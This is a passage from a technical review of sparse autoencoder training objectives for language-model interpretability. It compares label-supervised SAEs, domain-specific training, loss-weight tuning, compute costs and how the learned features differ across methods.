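The unscaled space therefore also depends on how the model's weights are written down. Many language models multiply each coordinate of the activation by a learned constant just before the output layer. Moving these constants into the output matrix changes the gains, and so the unscaled coordinates, without changing the model's behaviour. The logits stay the same, which is an argument for using them as the reference.

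Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) give a further argument for keeping the gains in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They propose that concepts which can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, should have perpendicular directions. Under some assumptions about how words are distributed, several coordinate systems satisfy this. They choose the simplest, which multiplies the activation by the square root of the covariance matrix of the output layer's word vectors. An activation's squared length in these coordinates is the sum of its squared logits, after subtracting the mean logit, divided by the number of words in the vocabulary. The proposal thus gives the same weights as training on logits.

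*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) supports the opposite choice. In its theory, gradient descent's built-in preference for certain solutions can make independent concepts almost perpendicular in the ordinary activations, even though the training objective doesn't require it. If so, the activations already have a suitable geometry, and scaling them by the gains would distort it.

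Checking which directions are perpendicular does not settle the choice. Yao and colleagues cite earlier findings that nearly perpendicular directions arise easily in high-dimensional spaces and that whitening alone can produce them. Xiao and Wilson tried to predict the better choice from the activations, using the overlap between examples and how unevenly the data vary in each coordinate system. In all 36 cases of new artificial data, they correctly predicted whether removing the gains would help. A similar predictor for label detection in real language models did worse than assuming no difference.

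Activations in earlier layers can also be scaled by their downstream effect. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) whitened the activations, rotated them to line up with the directions the next layer responds to most, and then multiplied each direction by the strength of that response. This removes the data's scaling but keeps the network's. In two small networks, one trained on modular arithmetic and one on images, the resulting directions were more relevant to the computation than principal components were. In GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M, they were no easier to interpret. However, the method can't find more features than the activation has dimensions, so superposition could explain this failure even if the scaling was right.

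## Can labels point an SAE at the features of a chosen task?

The objectives so far use the model's output, its gradients or a set of linear probes to determine what the SAE should preserve. A researcher who wants to understand one task, such as how a model sorts news stories into topics, can instead train the SAE with labels. One method trains a classifier on the latents together with the SAE. Another assigns each labelled concept its own latent. A task prior over probes also specifies which properties the SAE should preserve, but not which latent should represent each one.

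### A classifier that reads the latents

ClassifSAE is a TopK SAE for language models that classify text. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, train it on one activation per sentence, usually the one from which the model is about to predict the label. The dictionary has twice as many latents as the activation has dimensions, and each sentence activates ten of them. A linear classifier reads a reserved group of 20 latents and learns to predict the label that the language model itself gave the sentence, right or wrong. The full loss is

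0.01 × reconstruction error + classification loss + 0.01 × rate penalty

The reconstruction error is normalised so that always predicting the mean activation gives 1, and a small extra term penalises dead latents. The classification loss is a cross-entropy. The rate penalty discourages latents that are active on more than a tenth of the sentences. In a batch of 500, it sums all of each latent's activations except the 50 strongest.

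These weights strongly favour predicting the labels over reconstruction. An SAE that always predicted the mean would add only 0.01 to the loss, while a classifier guessing between two equally common labels would add 0.69. Latents outside the reserved group can still contribute to reconstruction, but they share the limit of ten active latents with the reserved ones.

ClassifSAE never runs the model's later layers during training. It uses the classifier in their place, which takes less compute. For Llama 3.1 8B, training took 14 minutes, compared with 84 minutes for HI-Concept, a rival method that does run the later layers.

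Le Bail and colleagues tested seven language models, with 110 million to 8 billion parameters, on four datasets: 120,000 news stories in four topics, 25,000 film reviews, 12,000 tweets labelled for offensive language and 45,600 labelled for sentiment. Each method had to supply 20 concepts. ICA (independent component analysis) splits activations into statistically independent parts. ConceptSHAP searches for directions that are enough to recover the model's predictions, and HI-Concept adds a loss term for how much removing a concept changes them. For the ordinary TopK SAE, a logistic regression picked the 20 latents after training. These are averages over all models and datasets:

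| Method | Predictions preserved | Label changes when a concept is removed | Similarity of activating sentences | Sentences that activate a concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 98.2% | 3.1% | 0.02 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 94.8% | 3.4% | 0.28 | 32% |
| HI-Concept | 99.2% | 21.0% | 0.12 | 51% |
| TopK SAE | 94.9% | 6.9% | 0.19 | 30% |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9% | 13.4% | 0.41 | 9% |

The label changes are counted only for sentences on which the concept was active. The similarity score, used as a measure of interpretability, comes from a separate model that compares sentence meanings.

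On average, ClassifSAE roughly doubled both the influence and the similarity score of the TopK SAE. HI-Concept's latents had even more influence, as expected, since the method trains for it. Removing a concept changed the label more often with ClassifSAE than with the TopK SAE in 20 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. One exception was Llama on the sentiment tweets, where removing a concept changed 19.7% of labels with ClassifSAE and 28.8% with the TopK SAE. But the 20 TopK latents preserved only 70.5% of the predictions there, and labels may change more easily when the reconstruction is that poor.

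The concepts seem to have become more interpretable mainly because of the rate penalty, not the labels. In a test on Pythia-1B and the news stories, the rate penalty, which uses no labels, produced most of the gain in similarity, and it gave the highest similarity when used on its own. The classifier increased the concepts' influence.

Because the classifier imitates the model, ClassifSAE can also help explain the model's mistakes. For example, a fine-tuned Pythia-1B classified a news story about Lithuania beating the United States at Olympic basketball as world news instead of sport. Two latents for sport were active, but so was one for world news, which responded strongly to the news agency's signature, "(AFP) AFP". Training the classifier on the correct labels would have favored suppressing that latent.

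### A latent for each concept

ClassifSAE does not specify in advance which concept each reserved latent will represent. Researchers who already have a list of concepts may want more control. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* points out that the concepts a user wants are often missing from an SAE trained without labels.

The Guided SAE of Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, gives each concept a fixed latent. (Its abbreviation is G-SAE, but it has nothing to do with the gradient-based g-SAE of Olmo and colleagues.) The same group had proposed an earlier version, aimed at concepts such as toxicity, in *SCAR* (2024). The loss is

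NMSE − (1/n) Σ [yᵢ log zᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − zᵢ)]

where the sum runs over the n labelled concepts, yᵢ is 1 if concept i is present and 0 if not, and a sigmoid function keeps each latent zᵢ between 0 and 1. The second term pushes each assigned latent towards its label, and both terms have equal weight.

Härle and colleagues trained Guided SAEs on Llama 3 8B for 26 concepts: toxicity, Shakespearean style, and 24 kinds of private information, such as names and phone numbers. They allowed 2,048 active latents per token, far more than the usual tens. The best single latent for a concept classified new text with an average accuracy of 86%, compared with 70% for an SAE trained on the same data without labels. The unlabelled SAE needed 41 latents on average to do as well. Removing the best latent lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points in the Guided SAE and by one point in the unlabelled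 SAE, so the labels had concentrated most of each concept in one latent. For all 26 concepts, the best latent was the one the loss had assigned. These results confirm that the training worked, but they measure how well latents predict labels, which is what the extra loss term trains.

The labels can also be cruder than the concept. The toxicity and Shakespeare datasets label whole texts, so every token in a toxic text counts as toxic, even harmless words at the start. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations on those words don't depend on the toxic words that follow. Härle and colleagues expect such tokens to average out over a large dataset. In their examples, the assigned latent was active throughout toxic sentences, while the second-best latent responded only to swear words.

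AlignSAE, from Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), adds more terms to keep the concepts apart. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented biographies of 1,000 people and asked it about six facts, such as a person's birth city or employer. The concept to detect is which fact the question asks for. Two wordings of each question supply 12,000 labelled examples. The SAE has 10,000 free latents and six reserved ones, and trains for 100 passes through the data without labels and then for 500 passes with five terms:

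- the squared reconstruction error, with weight 1
- an L1 penalty on the free latents, with weight 0.001
- an assignment loss, with weight 1, which is a cross-entropy that rewards the correct reserved latent for being the most active of the six
- a separation loss, with weight 0.01, which penalises covariance between reserved and free latents
- an answer loss, with weight 0.5, which rewards the reserved latent if a small network can predict the first token of the answer from its activation.

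The answer loss is an odd addition because the network receives only one number. This loss trains the latent for "university" to show both that the question is about a university and, through its strength, which one. Even if the SAE learns such a code, nothing suggests that GPT-2 uses it.

At the sixth layer, the correct reserved latent was the most active on every test question with familiar wording and on 91% of those with new wording. In a larger test with 91 relations from a public database of facts, it was the most active on 99% of training examples and 76% of new ones.

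Supervision can also take other forms. *Concept-SAE* (2025) trains part of the SAE to predict whether a concept is present in an image and where. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) drops the encoder. The researcher specifies which concepts are present in each input, and the method learns vectors for them. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025), which uses colours as its example, labels on 0.08% of the training samples were enough to organise the whole latent space. So a few labels may be enough, at least for simple concepts.

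### A label the model doesn't use

The main risk is that the loss ties a latent to a label even though the model doesn't use what the latent detects. Yang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they write that their one-to-one mapping "is a product of the supervised training objective". They take their results as evidence that a linear readout can recover the concepts from GPT-2, which is a weaker claim than saying GPT-2 uses them.

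Feature A from the earlier example, which has size 10 and almost no effect on the output, shows how this can happen. Suppose the labels mark the influential feature B, but A usually occurs in the same places. The encoder may then learn to detect A instead, because A is ten times as large. The latent would predict the labels well but detect a feature that the model hardly uses.

An intervention might not reveal the mistake. In ClassifSAE, the Guided SAE and AlignSAE, the label terms depend only on the latents, so they train the encoder, and only the reconstruction error trains the decoder. To reduce that error, the latent's decoder direction has to include whatever usually accompanies A, including B. Adding the direction to an activation could then shift the logit by up to 2.1, of which A contributes only 0.1. The intervention would seem to confirm that the model uses what the latent detects.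 Texts in which A occurs without B would reveal the mistake.

AlignSAE's own tests show how far detection and control can come apart. Yang and colleagues added the decoder direction of a different reserved latent, for example the one for "university" while the question asked for a birth date, and counted a success if GPT-2 then gave the name of that person's university. They repeated this after training without each of the label terms, using the best strength for each version:

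| Term left out | Correct latent, new wordings | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 85% |
| Assignment | 17% | 5% |
| Separation | 69% | 5% |
| Answer | 17% | 72% |

Chance in the middle column is 17%. Without the separation loss, the latents still detected the right fact most of the time but gave almost no control over the answer. Without the answer loss, they detected nothing reliably, yet pushing along their directions still changed most answers, though it took 50 times the strength that the full version needed. (The abstract of the paper gives the success rate of the full version as 94.8%, but the detailed results give 84.7%.)

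The gap was wider on questions that combine two relations, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The reserved latents identified both relations every time, but swaps succeeded in only 7.9% of cases, compared with at most 2.7% for an SAE trained without labels. Yang and colleagues explain that the answer depends on information spread over many earlier tokens, while their intervention changed only one. While GPT-2 was still learning this task, the latents identified the relations well before it could answer new questions, which the researchers interpret as the model "knowing" before "showing". These latents therefore matched their labels accurately before the model could make full use of the labeled information.

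### Controls

All three groups intervened on the frozen language model, but they tested different things. Le Bail and colleagues removed a concept and checked whether the prediction changed, which tests whether the model relied on a concept already present. This test is weakened by their having already removed everything outside the 20 reserved latents, including information the model might otherwise have used instead. The Härle and Yang groups mainly added directions, which tests whether the model responds to a change that may never occur naturally.

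Steering a model by adding a direction doesn't require an SAE. Härle and colleagues also steered Llama with the difference between its average activations on labelled examples with and without a concept. On a score that combines the strength of the concept with the quality of the text, this method reached 0.97 for reducing toxicity, almost as high as the Guided SAE (0.98) and slightly higher than the SAE without labels (0.95). For Shakespearean style, it reached 0.66, compared with 0.72 for the Guided SAE and 0.64 for the SAE without labels.

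The source of the labels matters too. ClassifSAE's labels are the model's own predictions, so a latent that predicts them is at least related to what the model did. The other two methods use labels that describe the text, and a model can represent a property of the text without acting on it.

None of the three groups reports training an SAE on shuffled labels. Härle and colleagues shuffled labels, but only to measure the chance level of their score. A latent trained on shuffled labels should fail to predict the correct labels on new text. If removing it or adding its direction still changed the output as much as it does for a properly trained latent, we could learn little about the concept from the size of that change. A harder control would use a real property that is irrelevant to the task. For the biography questions, that might be whether the person's name is more common among women.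 GPT-2 may well represent this property but doesn't need it to work out which fact to give.

Testing on held-out concepts would show whether labels improve the rest of the dictionary or only fill the latents reserved for them. Researchers could label half of their concepts, train the SAE, and check whether the free latents represent the other half better than an ordinary SAE does. None of the three groups ran this test either. Yang and colleagues held out wordings, which only shows that a latent doesn't depend on particular phrases. The closest result is that ClassifSAE found subtopics such as cybersecurity within the news categories. No label mentioned these subtopics, so the classification loss can't simply have copied them from the labels.

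Researchers can also avoid the problem by using labels only after the SAE is trained. *CASL* (2026), which studies image generators, trains an SAE without labels, fits a linear map between selected latents and human concepts, and then tests the result by intervention. Choosing influential latents after training also keeps labels from shaping the dictionary, but neither method can add a concept that the dictionary lacks.

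### Changing the data instead of the loss

Another way to aim an SAE at a subject is to train it on text about that subject with the ordinary loss. The choice of text changes how often each feature is active, and even under MSE, an SAE can learn a small feature like B instead of a large one like A if B is active often enough. A feature for a rare disease might well be a hundred times as common in medical papers as in general web text, so choosing the right text could have the same effect as adding a large weight to the loss.

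This approach needs a collection of relevant text but no list of concepts. A latent that matches a concept is better evidence than it would be under supervision, because the concept appeared nowhere in the loss. But the data can't separate features that the model uses from those it doesn't, because specialised text makes every feature of the subject more frequent, including ones like A.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared single-domain SAEs with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs on two Gemma 2 models. The single-domain SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance at every level of sparsity and had higher loss recovered. This would be expected if limited capacity causes much of the error, because a narrower domain has fewer features to fit into the dictionary.

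A specialised SAE may do worse on other text. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) therefore keeps the general SAE and trains a second one on the first's errors on specialised text, such as United Nations debates. One alternative, adding new latents to the old SAE and training them, reduced performance on general text. Another, replacing the latents that had changed most during further training, kept general performance but adapted less well to the debates. The second SAE gave the best balance, and its latents were less similar to the old ones than the other methods' latents were. This difference matters because an existing SAE can reduce its error on new text by adjusting many latents slightly, without any of them coming to represent something new.

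Le Bail and colleagues trained their ordinary TopK SAE on the same classification data as ClassifSAE, and Härle and colleagues also trained their unlabelled SAE on the same data as their labelled one. Both baselines are therefore domain-specific SAEs, which show the effect of specialised data without labels. On the news stories, removing one of the TopK SAE's concepts changed between 0.3% and 10.6% of labels, depending on the language model, while removing one of ClassifSAE's changed between 14.3% and 24.3%. Training on relevant text alone did not concentrate the model's decision in a few influential latents, even when a logistic regression had chosen the 20 most predictive ones.

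## How is the extra term tuned, and what does it cost?

Most of the objectives described so far add a term to the squared reconstruction error, and the researcher has to choose its weight. If the weight is too small, the SAE learns what it would have learned without the term, and if it is too large, the reconstructions get worse. Xiao and Wilson don't have to choose a weight, because the model's output matrix determines the gains they remove. The other methods do need one, and a weight that suits one model or layer can be badly wrong for another.

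### Different units

MSE is in squared units of activation, while KL divergence depends only on probabilities. A model can store the same information in activations twice as long without changing its output. A comparable SAE would then have four times the MSE and twice the L1 penalty, but the same KL divergence. Summing the squared error over the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, instead of averaging it, also multiplies the MSE by 768. Karvonen found that MSE was 50 to 1,000 times as large as KL divergence, depending on the model, the layer and whether he normalised the activations.

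Dividing each term by a measure of its size removes some of this variation. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik and colleagues divide the sum of the slopes by k², the maximum number of non-zero slopes, so the penalty doesn't grow merely because more latents are active. Braun and colleagues divide their sparsity coefficient by the number of dimensions in the activation, hoping it will then suit models of different sizes, but they did not test this in detail.

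### Tuning by hand

Braun and colleagues chose their coefficients by trial. The table gives the values for SAEs trained on GPT-2 small. Within each layer, the SAEs being compared increase the loss by similar amounts. λ is the sparsity coefficient, and β is the weight of the squared error at later layers.

| Layer | λ, MSE | λ, KL only | λ, KL and later-layer MSE | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
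| 6 | 4 | 3 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.05 |

The two coefficients depend on each other. At layers 2 and 6, where β was 2.5, adding the later-layer term required raising λ about 20-fold to keep the SAE sparse. At layer 10, where β was 0.05, λ hardly had to change. Changing one coefficient therefore means searching again for the other, and the best pair differs between layers of the same model.

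A third coefficient multiplied the KL divergence by 0.5. It was redundant, because only the ratios between the coefficients determine which SAE has the lowest loss. Braun and colleagues suggest fixing it at 1 in future. They did not try other weightings of the later layers and think better ones probably exist.

They chose learning rates by comparing curves of L0 against loss increase. Rates above 0.0005 sometimes gave better curves for very sparse SAEs, but could also make L0 climb steadily during training after an initial fall. They used 0.0005 with all three losses in the main experiments. They made most other design choices to get the best results from MSE training, often on the much smaller TinyStories-1M, and reused them for end-to-end training. Any resulting bias in the comparison probably favoured the MSE baseline.

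### Rescaling at every batch

Karvonen's fine-tuning method replaces the hand-tuned coefficient with a calculation. For each batch, the loss is

½(MSE + α · KL), with α = MSE/KL

If a batch has an MSE of 200 and a KL divergence of 0.5, then α is 400, the weighted KL term is 200, and the total is ½(200 + 200) = 200, the same as the MSE alone. Keeping the total unchanged matters for SAEs with an L1 penalty because it keeps the penalty's relative size the same. A penalty of 50 before fine-tuning is still a quarter as large as the rest of the loss. Without the factor of ½, it would be only an eighth as large, and more latents would become active.

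Training has to treat α as a constant within the batch. Otherwise α · KL would equal the MSE whatever the SAE did, and the KL divergence would have no influence on training.

Suppose an update would lower the KL divergence by 10%, to 0.45, and raise the MSE by 4%, to 208. With α at 400, the loss would fall from 200 to ½(208 + 180) = 194, so training would push the autoencoder towards this change. With a coefficient of 50 kept from another model, the loss would rise from 112.5 to 115.25, and training would push the autoencoder away from it.

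For small changes, the rule treats a 1% reduction in KL divergence as worth a 1% increase in MSE. This makes the method easy to transfer, and Karvonen found that rescaling at every batch did not harm the final loss. But there is no reason to expect equal percentages to lead to the right features. In the earlier two-feature example, the SAE kept the influential feature B only if KL divergence had a weight of at least 229 relative to MSE. Those numbers were invented, but Karvonen's range of 50 to 1,000 spans the threshold. Balancing the totals could therefore change which features an SAE learns in one layer but not in another.

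L0 drifted during fine-tuning, although the sparsity penalty from MSE training should in theory carry over unchanged, so Karvonen added a controller to adjust the penalty. After each step, it lowers the L1 penalty by 0.1% if too few latents are active and raises it by 0.1% otherwise. After 1,000 steps in the same direction, the penalty is either 2.7 times as strong or 63% weaker. A fine-tune on 15 million tokens with his batch size has about 7,300 steps, which is plenty to correct the sparsity.

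TopK SAEs need no such controller, which is one reason so many of these experiments use them. With other types, L0 can be so hard to control that no comparison is possible. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) tried to repeat the test of the probe-based loss with JumpReLU, an activation function that gives each latent its own threshold. The target was 32 active latents, with 5% tolerance, but four penalty weights gave between 35.6 and 38.6. Around half the latents were also dead, so Deshpande abandoned the comparison without checking which loss had done better.

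### A coefficient for gradients

In Olmo and colleagues' g-SAE, β sets how much the slope of the loss counts when the SAE chooses latents. Their value of 100,000 multiplies a typical score by about 3.5. They report that too large a value raises both NMSE and the loss increase, and conclude that the ranking needs the latent's own value as well as its estimated effect. If β were a million, the multiplier would be about 26, and the SAE would rank latents almost entirely by estimated effect.

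The effect of this coefficient, β, also depends on the units of the activations. If activations were twice as long and the later layers compensated, every slope would be half as steep and the typical multiplier would fall from 3.5 to 2.25. The slopes can also depend on the code. If a program averages the loss over all tokens in a batch before computing gradients, doubling the batch size halves the slopes. Olmo and colleagues kept their training settings constant across GPT-2 models of different sizes, so the gradient may have had more influence in some models than in others. Dividing each slope by the average slope would avoid this problem by giving β the same meaning across models and implementations.

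Poor tuning may also explain why Olmo and colleagues found training unstable with gradients in the loss, but they don't report which coefficients they tried.

### A rule fixed in advance

Before the main experiment, Deshpande decided to give the probe-based term the smallest weight that reduces distortion by at least 10% while keeping NMSE within 1% of that of an SAE trained on MSE. Deshpande tried seven weights from 0.03125 to 1 in short runs of 25 million tokens, using separate data to choose among them. This rule gave a weight of 0.03125, which Deshpande used in all three pairs of longer runs.

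Fixing the rule and separating the data prevent a researcher from trying many weights and reporting the one that happens to look best on the test. Both terms are unitless relative errors, which should help the same weight work on other models. The 9.1% reduction on a Pythia model used the same weight and narrowly missed the original threshold.

But 0.03125 was the lowest weight on the list, so a smaller one might have passed. More importantly, a tight limit on NMSE restricts what the new term can achieve. Squared error rises when an SAE drops large features with little effect on the model in favour of small influential ones. A rule that allows only 1% more error will tend to reject the weights at which such exchanges become common. This suited Deshpande's purpose of preserving more readable information without worsening reconstruction, but it would be a poor way to tune a sensitivity-weighted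 loss meant to change which features the SAE learns.

### The cost of each step

The table compares each method with standard SAE training on the same number of tokens. An SAE trained on MSE needs only activations, which researchers can compute once and store.

| Method | Extra work | Can it use stored activations? | Cost relative to standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe-based loss | Comparing ridge probes | Yes | 1.21 times per SAE step |
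| Jacobian SAEs | Slopes between active latents | Yes | 1.09 times that of two SAEs |
| g-SAE | Gradient of the model's loss | Only with stored gradients | No significant change on GPT-2 |
| End-to-end | Later layers, forwards and backwards | No | 1.9 to 3.3 times the runtime |
| Short KL fine-tune | The same, for the last 5% of tokens | For the first 95% | About 1.06 times the runtime |

These figures come from different hardware and models, and they don't all cover the same work. Deshpande measured 7.88 milliseconds per step with the probe-based loss and 6.49 without it, a 21.3% increase, but these times exclude computing the activations. If that took as long as the SAE step, the probe-based loss would add only about 11% to the total time. The extra memory was negligible, at about 6 megabytes.

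End-to-end training takes longer than MSE training, especially at early layers, because it runs forward and backward through every layer after the SAE. At layer 2 of GPT-2 small, KL-only training took 12 hours 24 minutes on one GPU, compared with 3 hours 45 minutes for MSE. At layer 10, the times were 10 hours 12 minutes and 5 hours 19 minutes. Braun and colleagues give the overall range as 2 to 3.5 times the runtime. Adding a term that compares later-layer activations lengthened training by no more than eight minutes, since end-to-end training already runs those layers.

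Karvonen reports that a training run with fine-tuning only for the last 25 million of its 500 million tokens took about half as long as end-to-end training. This fits the figures from Braun and colleagues. If an end-to-end step takes 2.1 times as long as a standard one, the fine-tuned run takes 0.95 + 0.05 × 2.1, or about 1.06, times as long as a standard run, which is about half the time of an end-to-end run.

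### Losing stored activations

The runtime for a single SAE understates how much compute end-to-end training takes, because researchers usually train several SAEs at different levels of sparsity. With MSE, they can run the language model once up to the SAE's layer and reuse the stored activations for every SAE. End-to-end training requires running the later layers again for each one.

Karvonen estimates how much more compute end-to-end training needs than standard training for six SAEs at a model's middle layer. He counts the two forward passes and one backward pass of end-to-end training as four times the compute of one forward pass. Standard training can stop its forward pass at the middle layer, which doubles the difference, and share that pass between the six SAEs, which multiplies it by six, for a total of 48. This is an upper limit, because the language model is frozen. The backward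 pass doesn't need gradients for the model's weights, and both that pass and the second forward pass can skip the layers before the SAE, which roughly halves the estimate to 24. The factor also applies only to running the language model, so total compute rises much less when training the SAE itself takes a lot of compute. Even so, Karvonen expects a short end-to-end fine-tune to save over 90% of the time in some common settings, compared with full end-to-end training.

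The extra computation also makes tuning harder. An end-to-end loss with a later-layer term has two coefficients to search over, and every combination needs its own run through the model. Gradient methods are easier to tune because researchers can store the gradients with the activations, but Chen and colleagues point out that existing stores usually lack them.

Another advantage of stored activations is that researchers can shuffle them, so a standard batch can mix tokens from thousands of texts. End-to-end training has to process whole texts to compute the effect on the output, so each batch contains many related tokens from a few texts. Karvonen tested whether this matters by fine-tuning with 2 or 32 texts per batch and found no significant difference on SAEBench. That test covered only fine-tuning, so shuffling might still matter over a full training run.

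### Time to reach a given loss

A method with slower steps can still finish sooner if it needs fewer of them. Chen and colleagues measured how long each method took to reduce the loss of Gemma-2-2B with an SAE inserted to 2.60. Training on MSE took 59 hours, and end-to-end training took 37 hours. Training on MSE and then adapting the model took 12 hours, partly because it needed about 130 times fewer backward passes through the model than end-to-end training.

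The differences grew below a loss of 2.60. The MSE-trained SAE never reached 2.59. End-to-end training reached it after 79 hours and reached 2.57 after 243 hours, while the adapted model reached 2.57 in 12 hours. End-to-end training takes more compute per token, but it was the faster way to reach a low loss without changing the model, at least among methods that use one objective throughout. Chen and colleagues did not tune the learning rate, and they note that end-to-end training might be faster with a better one.

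### What a fair comparison needs

A new objective should face the old one at the same L0, with a learning rate tuned for each, equal compute and several random seeds. Few studies meet all these conditions:

| Study | Same L0 | Learning rate tuned for each method | Training budget | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | Yes, by comparing curves | Yes, but the same rate in the end | Equal tokens, plus a longer baseline | 2 |
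| Olmo and colleagues | Yes | Not reported | Equal tokens | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | No | Loss compared at equal times | Not reported |
| Karvonen | Yes | No | Equal tokens | Not reported |
| Deshpande | Within about 2% | No, shared settings | Equal tokens | 3 |
| Xiao and Wilson | Yes | Yes, from two rates | Equal updates | 3 |

Only Xiao and Wilson meet all four, though with the small SAEs and training sets described earlier.

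The learning rate matters because a new loss term can change the size of the updates as well as their direction. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the average gradient was 0.12 for MSE training, 0.59 for KL only and 3.27 with the later-layer term. The larger the gradient, the fewer latents were in use. Braun and colleagues found that raising the learning rate also reduces this number, whichever loss they used. At layer 10, where β was much smaller, the later-layer term no longer produced large gradients, and both end-to-end SAEs had about the same number of latents in use. Part of the reduction in latents may therefore come from training dynamics rather than from the objective itself.

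End-to-end training uses more compute per token, so training on the same number of tokens doesn't equalize compute. Braun and colleagues partly addressed this by training MSE SAEs at layer 6 on twice as much data. By their timings, this would take about 9.5 hours, close to the 11.3 hours of end-to-end training on the original amount. The extra data brought no noticeable improvement, so a larger compute budget probably doesn't explain the advantage of end-to-end training in that experiment.

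Another option is to compare methods when they reach the same reconstruction quality, but this requires frequent measurements. Xiao and Wilson picked the first saved version of each SAE that explained 90% of the variance in the logits. On Qwen2.5, SAEs trained without the gains did better on new text by 0.0135. But the selected versions had overshot the target by different amounts, which gave the SAEs without the gains a lead of 0.0127 on the training data. Nearly all of their apparent advantage came from comparing the two methods at unequal points in training.

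Repeated runs matter most when the differences are small. Deshpande's three reductions in distortion differ by far less than the effect itself. The slight advantage of g-SAEs in loss increase and the slight lead of Karvonen's fine-tuned SAE over end-to-end training on Pythia-160M were not checked with repeated runs, so either could be within the normal variation between seeds.

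## Do the learned features themselves change?

A changed objective might make an SAE find features that MSE training misses, or it might only correct the latents that MSE training also finds. Researchers have to compare the dictionaries to tell which has happened. The usual measure is the cosine similarity between two decoder directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

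### Comparing directions

Braun and colleagues compared the three SAEs from layer 6 of GPT-2 small that they had matched for loss increase. For each latent, they found the most similar direction in each of three places: its own dictionary, an SAE of the same type trained with another random seed, and the MSE-trained SAE.

High similarity between latents in the same dictionary is a rough sign of feature splitting, because latents that split one feature tend to point in similar directions. The average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 0.166 lower in the KL-only SAE than in the MSE-trained SAE, and 0.04 lower in the SAE that also had a later-layer term. The number of latents in use did not explain the difference.

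Two MSE-trained SAEs with different seeds learned similar latents, and so did two SAEs trained with the later-layer term. KL-only SAEs with different seeds did not.

Few latents from the KL-only SAE had a close counterpart in the MSE-trained SAE. With the later-layer term, the latents fell into two groups, one that closely matched MSE-trained latents and one that was very different from them.

This second group is the best evidence that a downstream objective can change which features an SAE learns. Random variation between runs is an unlikely explanation, because both types of SAE were consistent across seeds. The MSE-trained SAE also had far more latents in use, so each latent had many possible matches. KL-only training also changes the dictionary, but it doesn't consistently produce the same new one.

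However, the MSE-trained SAE also had nearly twice as many active latents per token, so the difference in sparsity, rather than the objective, might explain some of the unmatched latents. A comparison at equal L0 would separate the effects of sparsity and objective.

### What appears and what drops out

To see what had changed, Braun and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the directions from both SAEs and inspected some of its regions by hand. The table gives the number of latents in each region. Its last row combines two similar regions.

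| What the latents respond to | MSE | KL and later-layer MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Late positions in a text | 91 | 18 |
| Markers between documents | 2 | 48 |
| "By" or "from" | 31 | 20 |
| "At" | 19 | 11 |
| Places where a word like "However" could start a new idea | 75 | 22 |

The MSE-trained SAE had about 1.7 times as many latents in use overall, so the counts for "by", "from" and "at" are roughly proportional to the totals. The later-layer SAE had far fewer latents for late positions and for words that start a new idea, though some of its position latents may lie elsewhere on the map. It had many more latents for document markers, but these look more like one feature split across several latents than newly found features. None of these regions contains a clear example of an important concept that MSE training missed.

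A clearer example of something that dropped out is the high-variance direction before layer 10 that hardly affects the output after the first token. The first token's activation is an extreme outlier along almost exactly this direction. Braun and colleagues measured the correlation between the original activations and their reconstructions along it. For the SAE trained with the later-layer term, the correlation was 0.996 at the first token but only 0.262 at later positions.

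The SAE had therefore stopped representing variation that the model barely used. It also did not learn the cluster of latents pointing away from this direction, a cluster that made up about 2% of the working latents in the MSE-trained SAE. That frees some capacity, but it doesn't show that the SAE used it for more important features.

### Latents selected by gradient

The g-SAEs of Olmo and colleagues had fewer dead latents than TopK SAEs at every sparsity tested. With three active latents per token, 95% of g-SAE latents were dead, compared with 98% for TopK SAEs. With 64 active, the figures were 19% and 26%. End-to-end TopK SAEs had as few dead latents as g-SAEs or fewer. With 32 active, 29% of their latents were dead, compared with 34% for g-SAEs.

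A latent counted as dead if it was inactive for five batches in a row. This definition is loose, because a latent for a rare topic could be inactive for that long. Some of the difference in dead latents could therefore come from how often latents activate rather than from how many are permanently inactive.

The median sampled latent was active on 0.24% of tokens in g-SAEs, 0.43% in TopK SAEs and 1.10% in end-to-end SAEs. The typical g-SAE latent was more specific, but g-SAEs also had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens. These samples may not represent the whole dictionaries. If the end-to-end SAE had 15,360 latents, like the SAEs in the main comparison, about 10,900 of them would have been working. If half of those were active on at least 1.1% of tokens, as in the sample, there would be about 60 active latents per token, but the SAE had only 32.

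On similarity between neighbours, g-SAEs moved in the opposite direction from the end-to-end SAEs of Braun and colleagues. Their latents were on average more similar to their nearest neighbours than those of the other types. To find out where the crowding occurred, Olmo and colleagues measured the slope of the model's loss along 30 latents from each part of the similarity distribution:

| SAE | Slope, middle of the distribution | Slope, most similar neighbours |
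|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| g-SAE | 2.54 | 2.86 |
| End-to-end | 2.50 | 3.43 |

The slopes are in hundred-thousandths. In g-SAEs and end-to-end SAEs, the most crowded latents point in more influential directions than less crowded ones, while in TopK SAEs crowding has little relation to influence. This suggests that both downstream-aware methods devote more latents to directions that affect the output.

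It is unclear whether this is an improvement. Latents that are close together might separate features that the model treats differently, or they might split one feature needlessly, and cosine similarity can't distinguish these cases. Olmo and colleagues also think that dead latents form the spike at the low end of the distribution. If so, g-SAEs could have a higher average similarity because they have fewer dead latents, even if their working latents are no closer together.

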